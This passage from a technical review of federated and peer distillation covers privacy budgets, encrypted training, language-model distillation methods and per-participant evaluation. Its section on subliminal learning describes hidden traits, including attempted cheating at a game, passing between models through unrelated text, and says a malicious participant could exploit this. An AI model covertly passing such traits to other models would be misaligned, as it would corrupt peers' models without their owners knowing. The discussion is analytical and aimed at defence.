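| Ordinary FedMD | – | – | 86.9 |
| Pooled baseline | – | – | 88.8 |

Although the budgets look excellent, $\delta$ is very large. It equals the probability that a given record enters the sample, and records in the sample get no protection. With 60 draws, about 18% of patients are exposed to whatever an attacker can infer. Sampling may even increase their risk, because a network trained on fewer images tends to memorise them more. Records outside the sample are completely safe, but only because the participant never uses them.

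The experiments show that participants can learn a lot from few private examples when they also exchange predictions. With only 16 draws, accuracy was 74.4%. Training the networks on labelled public images first also helped.

### Adding noise during training

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* tested this in DS-FL with CIFAR-10. Without noise, accuracy was 59.1% and the server identified 15.8% of training records at a 1% false-alarm rate. A small amount of noise reduced these figures to 48.7% and 2.9%. This attack nearly failed even though the formal budget was above 10,000, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Adding enough noise to lower the budget to 231, which is still far too high to be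 useful, reduced accuracy to 21.3%.

*P4* (Maheri, Siby and colleagues, 2024) reduces the accuracy lost to noise in three ways. As in ProxyFL, each participant keeps a private model that trains without noise and shares only a proxy trained with noise. The models receive fixed, hand-designed image features instead of raw pixels, so a single layer is enough to classify the images. Participants also form groups of four or eight with similar data. They choose partners by comparing model weights after a first round of noisy training, so the comparison doesn't expose unprotected weights. The method assumes that attackers are participants who follow the rules but try to learn about others' data.

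The main tests used $\varepsilon=15$, with $\delta$ equal to one divided by the number of local records, or about 0.003 to 0.005. Maheri and colleagues also varied $\varepsilon$ from 3 to 20. Even at $\varepsilon=3$, participants did better with P4 than when they trained alone without noise. This is a fairer baseline than the one in ProxyFL's hospital test, which included noise. Removing any one of P4's three parts usually made it less accurate than training alone.

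P4's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 58.6% to 62.2%. According to the paper's description, three quarters of each participant's images in the most uneven setting came mainly from one class. A model that always predicted that class would then score more than 75%, so either the test images had a different mix or P4 did worse than this trivial rule.

P4's privacy proof also has a gap, because it assumes that removing a record changes only that record's gradient. The proxy learns from the private model's predictions, and the private model trains on every record without noise, so removing one record can slightly change the proxy's gradients on all the others. Rescaling the features by their local average causes a similar problem. ProxyFL also trains its proxy on a private model's predictions. Participants could close the main gap by training the proxy with noise and only on labels, while still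 letting the private model learn from the proxy.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Tastan and Nandakumar, in *CaPriDe Learning*, use it to remove the need for public data:

1. Each participant encrypts its private images and sends them to the others.
2. In each round, it also sends its own encrypted predictions on those images.
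3. The other participants run their models on the encrypted images and calculate the distillation loss, still in encrypted form.
4. They return only the total over many images, which the owner of the images decrypts.

The raw data do leave the participant in this method, but in a form nobody else can read. The owner sees one total instead of a peer's prediction for each image. Tastan and Nandakumar argue that recovering individual predictions from this total is infeasible. Their argument is informal and gives no differential privacy guarantee, although they suggest that participants could add noise to the total. It also relies on participants sending their true predictions, which the others can't check because the predictions are encrypted.

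The published protocol doesn't specify how a participant learns from the total. Training requires the gradient of the distillation loss, which depends on the peer's logits for each image, and the total gives only the size of the loss. The reported accuracy therefore probably comes from training with unencrypted logits. In those tests, CaPriDe raised average accuracy over training alone by 1.6 points for two participants with similar CIFAR-10 data and by 5.5 points for ten. Parameter averaging without protection raised it by 3.5 and 15.4 points, respectively. On photographs of skin lesions, two participants gained about 1.7 to 1.8 points with CaPriDe and 1.0 to 1.9 with parameter averaging.

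Computing time is another obstacle. Running a model on 32 encrypted CIFAR-10 images took 110 seconds, and running one on 32 encrypted skin images took 15 minutes. In the two-participant CIFAR-10 test, processing each participant's 25,000 images under encryption would take about a day per round, or two and a half months for all 75 rounds. Tastan and Nandakumar suggest using a random subset of images in each round.

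Even a fast and complete version would not stop a trained model from leaking private data. Encryption hides messages and intermediate steps, but the decrypted result contains the same information as it would without encryption. If a network has memorised a patient's X-ray, anyone who can use that network may still detect this.

Participants can encrypt their predictions so that a server can decrypt only the average and can't study each participant separately. But if there are only two participants, either one can work out the other's prediction from the average and its own. Hiding individual predictions also makes it harder to use robust averaging against malicious participants. Participants can combine encryption with differential privacy, which solves a different problem.

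### Sending only the top answer

*Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) reduces the leak with *federated co-training*, in which each participant sends only its top class for each unlabelled public input. This withholds the small probabilities that can reveal class proportions and membership. The server takes a majority vote, and participants add the winning labels to their training data.

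Abourayya and colleagues tested five participants with similar data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, followed by the success of a membership attack. A score of 0.5 means the attack did no better than guessing, and 1 means it was always right.

| What participants sent | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 77, 0.73 | 74, 0.76 | 66, 0.73 |
| Parameters with noise | 68, 0.70 | 61, 0.69 | 56, 0.62 |
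| Soft predictions | 70, 0.61 | 78, 0.63 | 68, 0.60 |
| Top answers | 77, 0.52 | 78, 0.51 | 64, 0.52 |
| Top answers with random changes | 76, 0.51 | 75, 0.51 | 62, 0.51 |

Sharing top answers leaked much less than sharing soft predictions and reduced accuracy only on the brain scans. Sun and Lyu also found that sending top answers instead of logits slightly raised accuracy in FedMD-NFDP. Co-training on top answers does less well when participants have very different data. With ten participants and extremely uneven classes, co-training with majority voting reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for parameter averaging. Requiring 90% agreement raised co-training's accuracy to 73.6%.

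An average attack score can also hide severe leaks for a few people. An attacker who could identify 4% of the training records with certainty, but had to guess about the rest, would score only 0.52. Abourayya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss the risk to the most vulnerable records, and that a good test result does not guarantee privacy.

They therefore also tested a version with differential privacy, in which participants change some of their answers at random before sending them. The amount of randomness needed depends on how much one private record can affect the answers. The researchers estimated this by changing one record at a time in a Fashion-MNIST dataset, 100 times, and taking the largest effect. A different record could have a larger effect, so the stated privacy budget of 0.1 is an estimate, not a proven limit. They calculate a worst case of 5/3, but by their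 own definition each changed answer counts twice, which would make it 10/3. The guarantee also covers only one set of answers, but participants send a new set at every exchange.

### What the stated budgets cover

The privacy budgets in these studies aren't directly comparable because they apply to different attackers and leave out different sources of leakage. The accuracies come from different tasks, so only the change within each row is informative.

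| Method and data | Attacker | Stated budget | Not covered | Accuracy without and with protection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMD-NFDP, 60 draws, CIFAR-100 classes | Anyone who sees the predictions | $\varepsilon=0.20$, $\delta=0.18$ | Records in the sample | 86.9, 81.6 |
| P4, CIFAR-10 | Other participants | $\varepsilon=15$, $\delta=0.005$ | The private model's influence on the proxy | –, 58.6–62.2 |
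| Top answers with random changes, Fashion-MNIST | Server | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Repeated exchanges and unusually influential records | 84, 80 |
| DS-FL with noisy training, CIFAR-10 | Server | $\varepsilon=231$ | Class proportions | 59.1, 21.3 |

FedMD-NFDP leaves nearly a fifth of the records with no protection, even though its privacy budget of 0.20 is 75 times smaller than P4's, which would normally indicate stronger privacy. P4 adds noise to every record's contribution, but its budget is so large that almost any attack could succeed without violating the guarantee.

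An attack's measured success can sometimes show that a stated privacy budget is incomplete. Abourayya and colleagues also list a budget of 0.1 for parameter averaging with noise. If that budget covered everything the attacker saw, and $\delta$ were small, no membership attack could score above about 0.525, but theirs scored 0.70 on CIFAR-10. The budget may apply to only one round, or the attacker may have seen the parameters before the noise was added.

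## Peer distillation between language models

A language model is a classifier that makes a new prediction at every position in a text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If two hospitals fine-tune models to write discharge letters, the models can compare these probabilities after "The patient", again after "The patient has", and so on. For a text of $N$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the usual distillation loss averages over positions:

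$$L = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<n})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<n})\big),$$

where $y_{<n}$ is the text before position $n$. Codistillation trained early language models in much this way, but its two groups shared a vocabulary and could run each other's checkpoints. Organisations with different models may have neither advantage.

### The size of a prediction

Suppose the hospitals compare full predictions on a million tokens of public medical text, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and 2 bytes per probability. Each hospital then sends

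$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 100{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 200 \text{ GB}.$$

Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position reduces this to 300 MB, at 2 bytes for each probability and 4 for the token's index. Sending plain text would take about 4 MB.

Truncation discards the way the remaining probability is divided among the other 99,950 tokens. It can also distort training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a common form of the loss that adds up only the terms for the set $S$ of kept tokens. If the teacher gives those tokens a total probability of $Q$, the gradient for the student's logit $z_k$ is

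$$\frac{\partial L_S}{\partial z_k} = Q\,p_k - q_k \;\;\text{for } k \text{ in } S, \qquad \frac{\partial L_S}{\partial z_k} = Q\,p_k \;\;\text{otherwise}.$$

The second expression is always positive, so training lowers the student's score for every discarded token. Suppose the teacher gives "fever" a probability of 0.6, "cough" 0.3 and all other tokens a total of 0.1. If only "fever" and "cough" are kept, the loss is lowest when the student gives them 0.667 and 0.333 and gives the other tokens 0. Treating all the discarded tokens as one extra class would preserve their total of 0.1, but not how it was divided among them. When Tang and colleagues kept only the top token, every student became so bad at predicting ordinary text that the researchers excluded the results.

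Participants can also compare predictions at fewer positions. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026), they predict only the token that follows each of 2,048 short texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary and 1 byte per entry, each participant uploads 98.2 MiB per round, which takes about 39 minutes over a slow satellite link.

### Different tokenisers

Predictions line up only if both models split the text in the same places. *FedMKT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "utilize", which is one token for Bloom but two, "util" and "ize", for LLaMa2. FedMKT first builds a table that pairs each token in one vocabulary with the most similarly spelled token in the other, measured by *edit distance* (the number of letters to insert, delete or replace). It then aligns the two tokenized versions of the sentence. Where one token matches one token, it copies the teacher's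 16 highest logits to the paired entries. Otherwise, the student gets a plain label.

Similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning, so a table like this can move probability to an unrelated word. The paper pairs "util" with "utilize", which is three letters away, but "until" is only one letter away.

*Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) aligns whole words instead. If a model gives "util" a probability of 0.4 and then "ize" 0.9, it gives the whole word 0.36, which can be compared with another model's probability for the single token "utilize". The method must then divide each word's log-probability among the other model's tokens, which introduces some error. Sending text is simplest because any model can split it into its own tokens, but text contains only the tokens that the teacher chose.

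### Fixed text or the student's own text

Participants can compare predictions on fixed public text, as in FedMD, which lets them prepare the predictions in advance and reuse them. But a model in use continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it to sentences unlike any it saw in training. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher predict each next token. This requires regular access to the teacher, and the student's owner has to disclose the text. If the student was fine-tuned on patient records, the text might contain parts of them.

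In *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how similar a teacher and student need to be. They measured how much one teacher's ten most likely tokens overlapped with those of several students, using text each student generated. Students with more overlap gained more from distillation, with a correlation of 0.89 on one test of visual mathematics. But the gain must vanish as the models become identical, because the teacher would have nothing left to add.

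One method alternates between separate training and mutual distillation. It was tested on two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one specialising in text problems and the other in image problems. The text copy averaged 58.6% on text benchmarks, compared with 57.9% for a text specialist trained alone, and the image copy averaged 56.8% on image benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for an image specialist trained alone. Each copy also trained on the other's problems, so participants with private data couldn't use the method unchanged.

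Models can also exchange comments on each other's work. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) paired versions of Qwen3-8B that were stronger in different sciences. One model answers a question and the other comments on the answer without giving the solution. The first model then predicts each token of its answer again with the comment in its context, and trains to make the same predictions without the comment. Only text passes between the models, so their tokenisers needn't match.

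Across three pairings, all six models improved in both subjects. For comparison, the researchers trained each model on the same combined questions without a tutor, using two methods. One method lowered the score in the stronger subject for three of the six models. Tutored models scored 0.1 to 4.0 points higher than those trained with the better of the two methods, and 1.4 points higher on average.

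Bad comments can do harm, so a model may comment only if its shortfalls from the best scores in the two subjects, as fractions of those scores, total at most 0.2. Tutors that failed this test turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as those that passed. But the rule can block useful exchanges. If one specialist scores 100 in the first subject and 70 in the second, and another scores the reverse, each has a total shortfall of 0.3, so neither may comment even on its stronger subject.

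### FedMKT: small models and a large one

FedMKT connects participants that have small language models to a server with a large one. Every model trains only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of added parameters, while its original parameters stay fixed. One round works like this:

1. Each participant trains on its private data, runs its model on labelled public text, and sends the server its top logits and its loss on each example.
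2. The server aligns the tokens. For each example, it selects the participant with the lowest loss, and uses that prediction only if its own loss is higher.
3. The server's model trains on the selected predictions and the public labels.
4. The server sends back its own predictions and losses. Each participant aligns the tokens, keeps the predictions that beat its own, and trains on them and the public labels.

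The main experiment used four participants with different models and a server with LLaMa2-7B. Fan and colleagues divided each training set into five equal parts, one public and four private. The table shows how many points each participant gained over training alone on its private part. The last columns show the server's score before training, after FedMKT, and after training on all the data. Scores are accuracy in per cent for the first six tasks and overlap with reference answers for the last two.

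| Task | GPT-2-xlarge | OPT-1.3B | Bloom-1.1B | LLaMa2-1.3B | Server before | Server after | Server pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (RTE) | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 63.2 | 82.3 | 85.9 |
| Word meaning (WIC) | 3.9 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 50.3 | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 70.1 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| Common sense (CQA) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 |
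| Easy science (ARC-E) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 69.3 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Hard science (ARC-C) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Instructions (S-NI) | 6.3 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 27.7 |

All 32 gains are positive, but much of the improvement may not come from distillation. FedMKT's participants also trained on the labelled public examples, which doubled their labelled data, while the models trained alone never saw those examples. The labels had 90% of the weight in the participants' training on the public examples. A fair baseline would train each participant on its private data and the labelled public examples without exchanging predictions.

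The server's improvement also may not come mainly from the participants' predictions, since the server did about as well when Fan and colleagues repeated three tasks with one participant instead of four. On common-sense questions, for example, it scored 69.0% or 71.0%, depending on the participant's model, compared with 71.8% with all four.

In another comparison, with one participant, the participant's accuracy was 0.1 to 1.6 points higher when the server's model also learned than when it stayed fixed. Both versions appear to use the public labels, so this is better evidence that mutual transfer helps, but the effect is small.

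FedMKT's predictions on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens come to about 8 million numbers, not counting the token indices. Fan and colleagues compare this with the 1.3 billion parameters of OPT-1.3B. But training changes only the adapter, which probably has about 1.6 million parameters. Participants with identical models could therefore send less data by averaging their adapters than by exchanging predictions.

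### A matchmaker for peers

*Learning to Collaborate* (Singh, Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNEXA-FL, in which a central matchmaker pairs participants, who then exchange knowledge directly. The matchmaker never receives a model or a prediction. Each participant sends it a profile of 32 numbers describing its type of model, recent performance and the mix of problems in its private data. That mix can itself be sensitive, as a hospital's mix of diseases would be.

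For a teacher with profile $a$ and a student with profile $b$, the matchmaker joins the two lists into one vector $x$ and gives the pair the score

$$\theta\cdot x + \beta\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The first term predicts the benefit of the exchange. The second is larger for kinds of pairs that the matchmaker has rarely tried, so that it keeps exploring. $A$ records the pairs so far. The matchmaker picks the pair with the highest score, then repeats this with the remaining participants. In each pair, the teacher writes answers to a shared set of programming problems, and the student trains on that text. The student then reports how much its loss fell, minus a penalty for traffic, and the matchmaker updates $\theta$.

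Singh and colleagues write that joining the profiles lets the matchmaker learn how participants' features interact, but it can't do this with a linear score. If $\theta$ consists of weights $u$ for the teacher's profile $a$ and $v$ for the student's profile $b$, the predicted benefit is $u\cdot a + v\cdot b$, so the same teacher has the highest predicted benefit for every student. Once the matchmaker has decided who teaches and who learns, every way of pairing them has the same total predicted benefit. It can therefore identify good teachers and quick learners, but not which of them suit each other.

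The main experiment had six participants, each with 54 to 68 private programming problems, including some for validation. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Participant's model | Alone | With KNEXA-FL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 2.22 | 11.11 | 8.89 |
| Cerebras-GPT-590M | 0.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| BLOOM-560M | 6.67 | 36.67 | 30.00 |
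| Pythia-410M | 0.00 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 2.22 | 10.00 | 7.78 |
| Cerebras-GPT-590M | 0.00 | 7.78 | 7.78 |

All six participants gained with the matchmaker, but BLOOM accounts for over two fifths of the total gain. The reported average gains were 13.3% with the matchmaker, 8.9% with random pairs, and 6.7% when a fixed rule paired the participants with the most different data. The other five participants averaged 8.9% with the matchmaker, the same as all six with random pairs. Singh and colleagues don't give individual results for random pairing, so it is unknown how much the other five gained from it.

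The comparisons are also uneven. Participants in the solo runs trained for 12 rounds, while those in the collaborative runs trained for 20, and the fixed rule ran with fewer rounds and less data. A server-based method similar to FedMD peaked at 18.3%, above KNEXA-FL, then fell to 2.0%. However, the 2.0% figure comes from a run with four participants instead of six.

The test may have been very small. The paper describes 116 test problems, but every score in the table is a whole multiple of 1/90, which would fit nine problems with ten attempts each. If so, solving one problem on every attempt adds 11 points to a model's score, and BLOOM's lead could come from just two or three problems. All the real-model results come from a single random seed.

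SPADE-KD needs no central matchmaker, but Kuttivelil and Obraczka did not test it on language models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Language models can also transfer tendencies that nobody intended to share. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

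1. A hidden instruction tells the teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student, usually a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the numbers without the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although its training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, but not between models that started from different random parameters.

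Their theoretical explanation relies on the shared start. Suppose teacher and student both have parameters $\theta_0$, and a small training step changes the teacher's by $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ shows how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small step to match those outputs under squared error, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between the two changes is

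$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Whatever inputs the student is trained on, it never moves against the teacher's update $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step towards a preference for cats, a small enough student step will not weaken that preference in the student, and will usually strengthen it.

A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose its score for "cat" is $w_1+w_2$ and its score for some number is $w_1$. Training the teacher to score "cat" higher raises both weights by 0.1. This also raises the teacher's score for the number by 0.1, and a student that matches that score raises its own $w_1$ by 0.1. The student's score for "cat" therefore rises by half as much as the teacher's. Nothing would transfer if the model used separate weights for cats and numbers.

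The argument covers only small steps and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be. It neither guarantees nor rules out transfer between models with different starting points.

### When the effect appears

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same opening instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found it nearly absent in one of the models tested.

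Tang and colleagues challenge two of these limits. They found transfer when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than those in Nief and colleagues' tests. They also found it between models that differed in starting values, training text, size and architecture. The table shows results for students trained on numbers. A run counts if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

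| Teacher and student | Runs that count (%) | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same start, different training text | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different start, same training text | 48 | 3.4 |
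| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

The teacher and student don't need a shared starting point, but transfer is much stronger when they are exactly the same model. The medians include only successful runs, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. Among the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often needed long training that also damaged the student's general ability.

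The experiments with soft predictions are closer to peer distillation. The student continued ordinary text, and the researchers removed any text about the target animal. The teacher's predictions still passed on the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. The signal was less hidden here, because a teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentions one. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the effect. Some of it remained between identical models, but almost none passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

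Truncation offered no protection. Tang and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when they kept the top 5 to 30 tokens, a range participants might also choose to reduce traffic.

More complex behaviour can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. In another test, students trained only on numbers tried to cheat at a game in 58.3% of episodes. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that traits can pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's answers, though not for every trait or student.

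### Participants who fine-tune the same base model

Subliminal learning is strongest when models share a base model, as they do when hospitals fine-tune copies of the same one. Some methods require a shared base model, including *FLoKD* (2026), in which participants exchange the internal values their adapters produce on public data. If one hospital's model is trained on letters that habitually recommend its own clinic, its predictions on unrelated public text could pass that habit to the other hospitals' models. Checking the public text would not reveal the problem, and a malicious participant could exploit it.

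These experiments don't show that patient records pass between models in this way. They measured general preferences, skills and behaviours. Recovering a particular record is a different and probably harder task. The students also learned from a single teacher that had deliberately been given a strong trait, and most had no other training data. In peer distillation, a participant's own labels and the predictions of other peers might dilute one peer's influence, but none of these studies tested that.

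Choosing different base models may weaken the effect, but Tang and colleagues' results with soft predictions show that it isn't a reliable defence. Using different base models would also make tokens harder to align. A participant can instead test its model before and after an exchange on questions outside the shared task, to catch unwanted habits that would otherwise go unnoticed.

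## Measuring whether each participant gains

To find out whether a participant gained, an evaluation has to compare the participant's model with the one it would have had without its peers. Many experiments omit this comparison, as DFML's did, or make it unfairly, as FedMKT's and KNEXA-FL's did.

### A comparison that could show harm

Each participant needs up to four results:

1. It trains alone, with the same number of steps and the same public data as in the exchange. If the public inputs have no labels, it can train on its own earlier predictions for them, so that only the peers are missing.
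2. It trains with its peers.
3. It trains on everyone's private data together. This pooled baseline is usually possible only in simulations.
4. It takes part in parameter averaging, if all the participants use the same architecture.

The pooled baseline shows how much participants could gain. If it is no better than training alone, exchanging predictions probably won't help much either. Parameter averaging shows whether a simpler method would have done as well, but beating it doesn't prove that anyone gained over training alone. When Nguyen and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST very unevenly among six participants, FedeKD averaged 92.7% accuracy, compared with 47.3% for parameter averaging and 93.4% for training alone.

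Researchers should tune solo and collaborative training separately, because the step size can change which one gives better results. *Trapped by Their Own Rollouts* (2026) analyses a simplified model of two participants whose language models learn from a teacher's feedback on text they write themselves. Averaging the participants' parameters gave worse results than training alone at a step size of 0.02, but better results at 0.06. Training was stable in both cases, so a smooth loss curve would not have revealed the harm at the smaller step size.

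Each participant also needs private validation data for choosing settings and separate test data for the final result. In medical work, all of a patient's images should stay on the same side of the split, as in the brain-scan experiment by Mueller and Street, because a model can otherwise score well by recognising patients from its training data. Publishing the code would let others add a missing baseline, but only 22% of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed published theirs.

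### Own patients or everyone's

Suppose 90% of one hospital's X-rays show healthy lungs and 10% show pneumonia, while the two are equally common across all the hospitals combined. The table shows invented accuracies, in per cent.

| | Healthy images | Pneumonia images | Hospital's own mix | Everyone's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 98 | 50 | 93.2 | 74 |
| After the exchange | 92 | 80 | 90.8 | 86 |

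The same model is 2.4 points worse on the hospital's own mix of images and 12 points better on all participants' mix. The exchange raises the hospital's own accuracy only if pneumonia makes up more than a sixth of its images. The hospital might still prefer the new model, because missing a case of pneumonia can be much worse than a false alarm. It should therefore look at both tests and at the accuracy for each class.

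When participants start out lacking some of the classes, as in Afonin and Karimireddy's digit tests, a test on everyone's data can make almost any exchange look good. Kovalchuk and colleagues also measured accuracy on participants' own classes and found it was higher than when participants trained without communicating. That is better evidence of a gain, but they report only averages, so some participants may have done worse than they would have without communicating.

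*Query-based Knowledge Transfer for Heterogeneous Learning Environments* (2025) describes a network that learned a missing class from its peers but then did poorly on one of the classes it already had. Retraining only the final layer restored most of the lost performance.

### Four participants

In this hypothetical case, four participants test their models on their own data before and after an exchange.

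| Participant | Alone (%) | After the exchange (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82 | 80 | −2 |
| Second | 74 | 77 | +3 |
| Third | 61 | 70 | +9 |
| Fourth | 55 | 66 | +11 |
| Mean | 68 | 73.25 | +5.25 |

If a paper reported only the mean, this would look like a clear success, even though the strongest participant would have done better by not joining. The mean also gives every participant equal weight, regardless of how many patients each one treats. If the first participant treats more than about 79% of all the patients and the others share the rest equally, the average patient is worse off.

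Mueller and Street report two measures of such losses. The *negative transfer rate* is the share of participants that end up more than half a point below their local-only baseline, here 25%. The *negative transfer burden* is the sum of those participants' losses divided by the total number of participants, here 0.5 points.

The first participant's loss might still be chance. To judge this, it can run both models on the same test cases and count where they differ. A *positive flip* is a case that only the new model gets right, and a *negative flip* is one that only the old model gets right. With $b$ positive flips and $c$ negative flips among $n$ cases, the gain and its approximate standard error are

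$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If the first participant's two-point loss came from 22 positive flips and 30 negative flips on 400 test cases, its standard error would be 1.8 points, and the participant couldn't be confident that the exchange did any harm. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and the evidence of a loss would be convincing.

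More test cases make it clearer which of two trained models is better, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (2026) separates the question about the models a participant has actually trained from the question about the gain it should expect. Estimating the expected gain takes several training runs with different random seeds.

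Flips also show how many corrections and new errors make up a net gain. On DomainNet, a set of images in six styles such as sketches and paintings, Mueller and Street found that mutual distillation corrected 12.6% of the local models' predictions and made another 8.6% wrong, for a net gain of 4.0 points. On another 31.1% of the images, a participant's local and distilled models were both wrong but at least one other participant's local model was right. This suggests that much useful knowledge never reached the participants who needed it, although with 12 models choosing among ten classes, some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses.

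### Which participants gain

Mueller and Street made the broadest comparison of individual gains, with eight settings and three random seeds. They tested federated mutual learning (FML) and their own method, FedDES, which doesn't use distillation. Each FedDES participant keeps its own trained model, collects the other participants' models, and learns which ones to trust for each input.

The table shows average scores out of 100 and the percentage of participants who scored more than half a point lower than they did training alone. The scores are accuracy for classifying images, balanced accuracy for predicting deaths and cell types, and average precision for detecting fraud.

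| Task | Participants | Alone | FML | Worse off | FedDES | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, concentration 0.5 | 20 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 11.7 | 74.1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, concentration 0.3 | 20 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 8.3 | 77.7 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, concentration 0.1 | 20 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 15.0 | 89.6 | 3.3 |
| Images in different styles | 12 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 19.4 | 57.3 | 0 |
| Tumours in brain scans | 8 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 20.8 | 92.2 | 8.3 |
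| Deaths in intensive care | 50 | 66.2 | 68.1 | 32.0 | 73.1 | 15.3 |
| Cell types | 4 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 16.7 | 98.1 | 8.3 |
| Payment fraud | 5 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 60.0 | 25.1 | 13.3 |

FML raised the average in seven of the eight settings, but it left 8% to 32% of participants worse off in those seven. Its largest average gain came on images in different styles, where it also left a larger share of participants worse off than in any of the CIFAR-10 settings. FedDES did better throughout, but it requires participants to disclose whole models and run all of them on every new input.

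Some participants that appear to lose may do so only by chance. The smallest intensive-care datasets have about 300 stays, with 15% held out for testing, and at most 23% of patients died. That leaves roughly ten deaths in the test set, so changing one prediction about a death moves balanced accuracy by about five points, far more than the half-point margin.

The worst result in a group can also reflect chance. On one set of retinal images, FedeKD left the average error almost unchanged, but the error of the worst-off participant rose by 0.17, compared with an average error of 1.24. The six participants had an average of only about 50 test images each. Even if the exchange had no real effect, at least one of the six would usually appear to lose by chance.

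**Heterogeneity** is the factor researchers have most often tried to isolate, though not always successfully. In the CIFAR-10 rows, FML's average gain fell from 2.6 points at a concentration of 0.5 to about 1 point at 0.1. But the lower concentration also made dataset sizes less equal, with 1,400 to 5,000 images per participant at 0.5 and 300 to 7,400 at 0.1. It also left most participants with fewer classes to tell apart, which made training alone easier. Kovalchuk and colleagues isolated heterogeneity better by changing the number of classes while keeping the amount of data constant, but they don't report gains by participant. In a separate test where all 20 participants had 100 images of every class, one round of distillation raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 58.0%.

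Participants with **less data** tend to gain more from collaboration, although much of the evidence comes from parameter averaging. *FedIncome* (2026) measured how well lenders' models predicted borrowers' incomes at a later date. Compared with training alone, collaboration raised the share of variation the models explained by 15.2 percentage points for participants with little data, 6.8 for those with a medium amount, and 2.7 for those with the most. The smallest hospitals also generally gained most in Chen and Yuan's gossip experiment. In both studies, the participants differed in ways other than data size. Small participants may not help the others, however. According to a theoretical analysis in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (2026), the first few participants with little data can make a shared model worse, while a larger number of them improves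 it.

**Model capacity** is easy to vary on its own in a simulation. *Federated Reasoning Distillation Framework with Model Learnability-Aware Data Allocation* (2026) kept the participants' small language models fixed while changing the size of the server's large one, then kept the large model fixed while changing the small ones. In both cases, the benefit depended on which models were paired. In experiments on shared data, a strong network could also lose accuracy by learning from a much weaker peer.

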